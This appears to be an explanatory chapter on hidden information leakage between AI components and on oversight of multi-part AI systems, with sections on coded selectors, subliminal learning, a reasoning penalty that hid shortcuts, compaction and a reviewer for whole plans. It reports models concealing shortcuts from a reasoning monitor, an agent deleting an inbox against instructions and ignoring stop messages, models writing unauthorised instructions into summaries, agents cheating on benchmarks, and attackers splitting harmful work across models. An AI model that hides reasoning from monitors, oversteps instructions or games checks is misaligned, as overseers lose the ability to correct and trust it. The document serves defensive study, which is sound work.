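*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) explains how this can fail. Suppose the selector, which sees the whole review, classifies it and then picks the first word if it is negative or the last word if it is positive. The predictor can be right every time by checking which end the word came from, even though the word itself doesn't explain the classification.

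Something similar seems to have happened with beer reviews. A method from 2016 tended to select colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown" when classifying reviews of a beer's appearance. Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal "positive" and others "negative".

The paper measures the problem by training another model on the words that the selector left out. If the selected words contain the evidence, the remaining words should be much less useful. The selectors below picked about eight words per review. A classifier that read the full text was right 87.1% of the time.

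| How the words were chosen | Accuracy from the selected words | Accuracy from the words left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| By the 2016 method | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| By a selector that first predicts the answer | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| By the same selector, penalised for leaving useful words out | 85.3% | 73.6% |

In the third row, the words the selector left out were more informative than those left out by random selection, so it was mostly passing on its own answer. A builder who checked only the middle column would miss this and think the result was excellent. Penalising the selector for leaving out useful words fixed much of the problem and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

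Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, give a more extreme example with handwritten digits. A selector passed on a single pixel of each image, and the predictor named the right digit 96.0% of the time. The pixel's position can encode the digit, although no single pixel contains enough evidence to identify it that accurately. A 28×28 image has 784 positions, so the choice of position can carry up to 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3.

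The researchers exposed the code by training a separate evaluator on images with randomly chosen pixels hidden. The positions of the visible pixels therefore carried no information about the digit, and the evaluator had to learn from the pixels' values. When given the pixels the selector had chosen, this evaluator identified the digit correctly 11.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Training the predictor on random selections in the same way also works as a remedy. With this training, accuracy was 93.8% with the system's own predictor and 86.7% with the independent evaluator, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw the full image. Two radiologists later ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays. The remedy had an average rank of 1.08, and the method that had used one pixel per digit had an average rank of 3.57.

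A selector can also use a fact without passing it on. In the paper's medical example, a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting a patient's risk of death. The selector can read the blood test, then pass on the more useful image without the test result. On artificial data with this structure, three methods that trained both parts together passed on the deciding feature only 24–62% of the time.

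The same possibility exists whenever one model call picks the facts that another reasons from, as in Selection-Inference.

### Number lists that pass on a preference

Information can also get through a message that contains nothing relevant at all. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a preference from another model's lists of numbers, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment:

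1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
3. They trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on those replies. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

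Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). With another system prompt, the figure reached 97.9%.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal values in a particular direction, and that this slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student that learns to write the same numbers acquires a similar shift. Because the student is a copy of the same model, the shift also has the same effect on its answers about animals. When the researchers reversed the student's shift in that direction, more than half of the effect disappeared. This also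 explains why the preference usually doesn't pass between unrelated models, whose internal directions have different meanings.

In both papers, the effect appeared only with LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights, and disappeared when the whole model was trained. Some animals never transferred. The student also needed the same system prompt in testing as in training. The student that mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers did so in only 0.9% under the default prompt. Cloud and colleagues did find the effect in OpenAI's models using the company's training service, but OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains them.

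The main lesson for builders is that after a filter removes every mention of a subject, training on the remaining text may still affect what a model does about that subject. Blank and colleagues found the same mechanism when the teacher wrote code or paraphrased text.

### Why training produces leakage without any intent

None of these networks needed a goal of deceiving anyone. Training changes the weights in whatever direction improves the score, and the score doesn't depend on whether a message is honest or coded.

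CycleGAN was scored on how exactly it could recreate a photograph from a realistic map. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so a map with only the proper contents doesn't hold enough information to recreate the exact one, but a faint pattern in the map can supply what is missing. *G* also became more sensitive to such patterns as training continued, so smaller changes to a map were enough to produce a chosen photograph.

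Jethani and colleagues prove a similar result for selectors. Suppose the input fully determines the answer, there are no more possible answers than input features, and training penalises each selected feature. Then the best-scoring selector picks at most one feature. Selecting five words of real evidence incurs a larger penalty than selecting one word as a signal, so successful training leads the selector to use the signal.

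In both cases the researchers trained the sender and receiver together, which let the receiver's errors shape the sender's messages. Training the parts separately removes this pressure, as it does in a concept bottleneck, but it doesn't prevent every leak. The teacher model passed on its preference for wolves even though it wasn't rewarded for doing so and the student had no influence on it. Information also leaked through the X-rays, where there was no sender.

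Leakage inside a single network, as in SoLU models and in image transformers without registers, can arise in the same way.

### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

A builder who sees signs of a problem in a model's messages may be tempted to penalise those signs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident. A penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

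Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
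| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start.

In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the part of training that gave the penalty, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change. But this was one small run, and the figures don't show whether the model left its reasons unwritten or needed less written reasoning to take a shortcut. Google cites this result to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

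### Swapping the hidden input

To test the lender's two components, the builder first repeats the earlier swap, changing only the postcode and running the whole system.

Language models sample their output, so the builder needs many runs of each version. Suppose the system approves an application in 50% of 1,000 runs with one postcode and in 52% of 1,000 runs with the other. Chance often produces a gap that size, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points.

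If 1,000 different applications show no effect, the builder can estimate how common an effect could still be. An effect that occurs in a share *q* of applications would escape all 1,000 tests with probability

(1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰,

which is about 5% when *q* is 0.3%. So the builder can be fairly confident that the postcode matters in fewer than 3 applications in 1,000, provided that future applications resemble the ones tested. That condition matters. Anyone who tested Nief and colleagues' student only under the default system prompt would have found almost no sign of wolves.

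Swapping the hidden input doesn't show whether a permitted input already reveals it. If the postcode field is changed, for example, the bank statement still lists shops on the north side, which can still reveal the original postcode. A swap can't be done at all for race in an X-ray, because there is no field to change.

### Predicting the hidden input from the message

Next, the builder collects summaries together with the true postcodes and trains a model to predict the postcode from the summary. The builder also needs a baseline, because even an accurate summary of someone's income gives some information about where they live. Suppose a model can tell north from south 60% of the time from the true income and debt, and 75% of the time from the summary. The summary then contains information about the postcode that income and debt don't explain.

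Running the same test on the permitted inputs shows whether they reveal the postcode before the summariser processes them. If they do, the builder has to remove or coarsen an input, and rewriting the summaries won't help.

A failed prediction may only mean that the predictor was too weak. On Velichkovska and colleagues' data for Black and White patients, a simple statistical model reached an AUC of 0.61 and a more flexible one reached 0.74. A test for one exact trait may also miss some of what got through. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models can pick up traits related to the teacher's as well as the teacher's own.

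As with any probe, a successful prediction doesn't prove that the decider uses the information. The swap test is better evidence about that.

To test whether the summariser has taken over the decision, the builder can compare the decider that trained with it to a model or person who has never seen its summaries and has to take them at face value. If the trained decider does far better, the summaries probably contain a code. With the single-pixel selector, the trained decider scored 96.0% and the outside reader 11.4%. The test only works if the outside reader hasn't trained on the summaries, since a retrained evaluator can learn the code too, as Jethani and colleagues point out.

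### Rewording the message

If the summary contains extra information, the builder can check whether that information is in the wording. Someone else rewords each summary without changing its meaning, and the builder measures how much the system's performance falls. This is the textual equivalent of adding noise to CycleGAN's maps.

A fall in performance is ambiguous, because the rewriter may have dropped a real detail or the decider may do badly with an unfamiliar style. The builder can test whether style is the cause by training a new copy of the decider on reworded summaries. If that copy recovers the lost performance, style was the cause.

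If performance doesn't fall after the rewrite, that is weaker evidence against a leak than it seems, because a faithful rewrite keeps the choice of facts. If the summariser mentions debts only when it has settled on a refusal, every good paraphrase will preserve that signal. The rewriter shouldn't see the hidden input, since it could then add another leak. Given the results on paraphrased text, it is also sensible to use a model of different origin if anyone will train on the rewritten summaries.

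When a model's parts exchange internal values instead of text, as in latent reasoning, testers can't disrupt hidden messages by rewording the text. The closest substitute is adding noise to the values, but messages encoded to tolerate noise would still get through.

### Counting what the message could carry

The experiments so far can miss a code that nobody thought to look for. Limiting the size of the message restricts how much information any code can carry, including an unknown one.

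Suppose a summary has 40 places where either of two wordings would do equally well. Each free choice carries one bit, so the summary can carry 40 bits besides its ordinary meaning. The number of different hidden messages is

2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776,

or about 1.1 trillion. Identifying one postcode out of a million takes only 20 bits.

The choices carry less if the summariser has to keep to normal usage. If one wording is normal 90% of the time, a choice that keeps to those proportions carries

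−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so 40 of them carry about 19 bits. That is still nearly enough for the postcode.

The builder can reduce the capacity by replacing the summary with a form. Ordinary software copies the income and debt from the record, so the summariser has no control over them. The summariser only picks one of four categories for how secure the applicant's job is, which limits it to 2 bits per form. The decider loses any other information a written summary would have contained, so the builder should measure how much worse its decisions become.

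Two bits can't identify a postcode, but they can distinguish north from south, and one bit is enough to pass on a finished decision. A low capacity therefore limits how much detail gets through but doesn't rule out harm. The count also has to include every message, so if the two components exchange ten forms about the same applicant, the limit is 20 bits again.

The bound is a maximum, and most systems probably stay well below it. But it doesn't depend on the weights, so later training can't make it wrong.

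### Testing again after further training

The other results apply only to the version tested. In Google's run, the share of unmentioned shortcuts more than tripled within one period of training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that eleven small models became better at passing on a preference as pretraining went on. A model that passes a leakage test early in training may fail it later, even if its design has not changed.

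The builder should therefore repeat the tests after every update to either component, even one meant only to improve performance. Repeating them on new data is also worthwhile, because Nief and colleagues found that the strength of the effect depended much more on which random set of numbers the teacher had produced than on chance differences in the student's training.

Builders who retest often may be tempted to train the system on the tests. This can help, as it did when *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* penalised selectors for leaving out useful words. But a test that is part of the training score is no longer independent evidence, because the system may have learned to pass it in a way the builder didn't intend. At least one test should stay out of training, and the builder shouldn't keep adjusting the training score until the system passes that test.

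## Checking for harm that no single component can see

A system can pass every leakage test and still do harm, because a restriction can also hide what a task is for. A component that doesn't know its task has a harmful purpose can't refuse it for that reason. It may also miss a mistake that would be obvious to someone with all the information.

### Three ordinary tasks

Suppose one person gives these tasks to three separate workers, who may be people or models.

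| Task | An ordinary reason for it |
| --- | --- |
| List the customers over 75 | A company wants to offer them large-print bills |
| Write a letter in the style of a bank, asking the reader to settle a small fee | A bank has a fee to collect |
| Build a page that takes card payments | A shop is going online |

Together, they are a fraud against elderly people.

Non-interference guarantees that the letter writer can't catch it. If an honest bank would send the worker exactly the same text, the worker's response can't depend on who is asking, so

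*P*(refuse | fraud) = *P*(refuse | honest request).

Safety training can only raise or lower both probabilities together. If a worker refused every such request, that would stop the fraud but also deny the letter to every bank that needed it.

Mistakes get through in the same way, like the flat fee that the worker with the streetlight bill didn't know to mention.

### Harm divided among models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that two models together could do harmful work that neither did alone. The more capable model refused the work, and the weaker one complied but lacked the skill. On a harmful coding task, the pair with the largest gain succeeded about 43% of the time, while each model alone succeeded about 3% or less. Splitting the task but giving every part to the same model hardly helped, so the gain came from combining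 a skilled model with a compliant one.

Some other weak models succeeded about a quarter of the time alone, so they had less to gain. The models date from 2024 and another model graded the results, so the exact figures matter little now. But the problem remains, because a company that tests only its own model would have found nothing wrong with either member of the pair. Jones and colleagues recommend testing combinations of models and repeating the tests as other developers release new ones.

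Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation from the same year that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The company attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers' software kept track of the overall plan and gave Claude, Anthropic's model, small technical tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per target.

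The attackers also lied about their purpose, telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They were eventually exposed by their sustained pattern of activity, which was not visible in any single task. Anthropic could see this pattern because it received all the requests, but by then the attackers had already launched their campaign.

### When an agent loses its instructions

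A component can also lose information. When an agent's context fills up, the software usually has a model summarise the work so far, then replaces the old text with the summary. Developers call this compaction. It limits what the agent can see, though nobody chose the limit for safety.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an agent called OpenClaw had deleted her email inbox even though she had told it to ask first. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the same arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox. According to Yue, quoted in Willison (2026), the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent ignored several messages telling it to stop, and Yue had to run to the computer.

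This is one user's account, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for approval, then had it continue after compaction.

| Stage | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
| --- | --- |
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

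Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries left it out (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summaries kept it (8%). Losing the instruction therefore explains most of the deletions. But the last row shows that repeating it didn't fully solve the problem, perhaps because some summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

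Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested the cause more directly by putting an omitted company rule back into a summary. The model GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of trials when the summary omitted it, and in none when the same summary included it. The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% of the time with summaries by a DeepSeek model.

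Compaction mostly weakened rules that a model wouldn't follow unless told to, such as a spending limit. Across seven models, violations of such rules rose from 0% to 50%. Violations rose by only 6 percentage points for rules against things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as revealing someone's social security number. A builder who tests an agent only on obviously harmful requests could miss the problem.

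Stronger models also lose rules when they write summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

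In real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from its saved files, but the files don't record that the user said not to touch something. Task scores therefore don't reveal the loss. (Lost rules don't explain all the cheating, however. When agents in this experiment cheated, they started before the first compaction.)

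Summaries can gain instructions too. In September, OpenAI disclosed that some models in training had written unauthorised instructions into their summaries, according to *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026).

The simplest remedy is to keep standing instructions out of the text that the software summarises. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the software left intact. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy users' instructions into a separate list and added the list to each summary. This preserved over 90% of the instructions, compared with an average of 17% for the ordinary methods they tested. For serious actions such as deleting email, a builder can also make the software require approval, so that the safeguard doesn't depend on what remains in the model's context.

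### More context isn't reliably safer

These results don't necessarily mean that every component should get as much context as possible. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) found that long contexts can raise or lower a model's refusal rate. Its experiments gave agents harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 tokens of random text.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused, no added text | Harmful tasks refused, longest text |
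| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-nano | About 5% | About 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | About 80% | About 10%, or about 40% |
| GPT-5 | Very high | Very high (tested to 150,000 tokens) |

For Grok 4 Fast, the paper reports a final rate of about 10% in its abstract but half the original 80%, or 40%, in its results section.

The change in refusals doesn't directly measure the change in risk, because the models also got worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on those tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. An agent that refuses less but can't complete a task isn't more dangerous in practice. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals.

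Random text is also a poor substitute for the context that the letter writer in the fraud lacks. The experiment shows that a long context can disrupt a model's judgement, but it doesn't test whether a relevant fact would improve it. The letter writer might need only one sentence, such as "the payments go to a private account".

Some newer models are steadier over a long task. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often an agent that had refused a harmful request carried it out later in the same task. This happened after at most 10% of refusals by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, but after 47% by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% by Mistral Large 3. A builder therefore has to test the particular model on tasks of the kind and length it will handle.

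### The bureaucracy where everyone just does their job

Arguably, separate workers make a system more transparent, even if none of them sees the whole. In a bureaucracy where every clerk did the assigned job and wanted nothing else, a clerk would stamp a form because it was complete, without considering the consequences. Nobody would set up a secret department unless a superior asked for one. Anyone could then find out what the bureaucracy was doing by following the official flow of documents.

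The argument depends on each component having no goal beyond its assigned task, which training doesn't ensure by default. Officials try to make their own departments look good and tell the boss what she wants to hear. A model trained with rewards may likewise learn to please whoever gives them, even if its tasks are short and it starts each one with an empty memory.

It also requires the official documents to contain everything that matters. A reader who sees only the documents will miss office gossip, the human equivalent of leakage.

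The fraud meets both conditions. All three workers did exactly what they were told, and every message is on file. The official record would expose the fraud to anyone who read it, but nobody in the system was assigned to read it. This kind of transparency helps only if someone reads the whole record and understands what the messages accomplish together. If the three workers belong to different companies, there may be no complete record.

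### Comparing the remedies

A builder can add someone to read the record, tell the workers more, or prevent certain tasks from being combined.

| Remedy | How it could stop the fraud | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review of the whole plan | A reviewer sees all three tasks and who requested them | The person spreads the tasks over several companies |
| Purposes passed along with tasks | The letter writer learns where the payments go | The person lies about the purpose |
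| Limits on combinations | Software blocks jobs that select people by age and then ask them for money | Nobody thought to list the combination |

A reviewer has to check the whole plan before the harm is complete. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines a harm window, which runs from an agent's first commitment to anything harmful until the action that achieves the overall goal. In its example, an email at message 68 completes the harm. A monitor can get credit for raising the alarm at message 25, but an alarm at message 71 is too late. In the fraud, the window ends when the letters go out, so the software should hold them until the reviewer has approved the plan.

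An audit afterwards can still establish who was responsible, although it can't restore deleted emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that the researcher Kate Crawford called for an audit of the whole "agent train" after the OpenClaw case.

A list of the tasks, who requested them and where each result goes would be enough to make the reviewer suspicious here, without customers' names or the rest of the data. A short list also avoids the problems of long contexts. If a planner writes a program before any untrusted text arrives, that program already contains most of the list.

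False alarms may be the biggest drawback of this check. Suppose 1 plan in 10,000 is harmful, and the reviewer catches 90% of harmful plans but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million plans, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 9,999. A person checking the flagged plans would find about 111 harmless ones for every harmful one, and might start approving flagged plans without much thought.

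**Passing along the purpose of each task** takes little effort and helps with honest mistakes. If the worker with the streetlight bill is told that the town wants to estimate its savings, the flat fee becomes worth mentioning. This is much weaker against deliberate misuse, because attackers can lie about their purpose, as those in Anthropic's report did. Facts that the software can check are better than stated reasons. For example, the software could check whether the requester's account belongs to a bank and pass the result to the letter writer.

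Telling a component the purpose of its task also weakens the restriction. When Anthropic's 2023 model answered sub-questions in separate calls, it was less easily swayed by a user's wrong suggestion. Including a purpose such as "we need to show that the lights will pay for themselves" could bring that kind of bias back.

A system can limit which tasks may be combined, as banks do when they stop the employee who adds a new payee from also approving the payment. Software can enforce such a rule without judging anyone's intentions. Deciding which combinations to forbid is difficult, because 100 types of task form 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, and many harmful combinations also have honest uses. For example, a charity for older people might well select donors by age and send them a payment link. Limits therefore work best for a few dangerous combinations, with a person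 able to approve exceptions.

### Trusting the reviewer

Reviewing the whole plan brings back the kind of component the restrictions were meant to avoid, one that sees everything and whose reasoning people may be unable to follow. A reviewer model with harmful goals could approve harmful plans. Even a well-meaning one could make the same mistakes as the planner, especially if both are copies of the same model.

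A builder can limit what the reviewer does instead of what it sees. If the reviewer has no tools and can only approve or stop a plan, it can't carry out a fraud itself or send detailed instructions to the workers. It can still do damage by approving the wrong plan or blocking useful ones. The reviewer and the planner are less likely to make the same mistakes if the reviewer is a different model, or a person for the most serious decisions.

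The builder can also mix known harmful plans in with the real ones to measure how often the reviewer misses a harmful plan. If the reviewer catches all of 100 planted plans, the builder can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of plans like those. That figure applies to real use only if real harmful plans resemble the planted ones and the reviewer can't tell when it is being tested.
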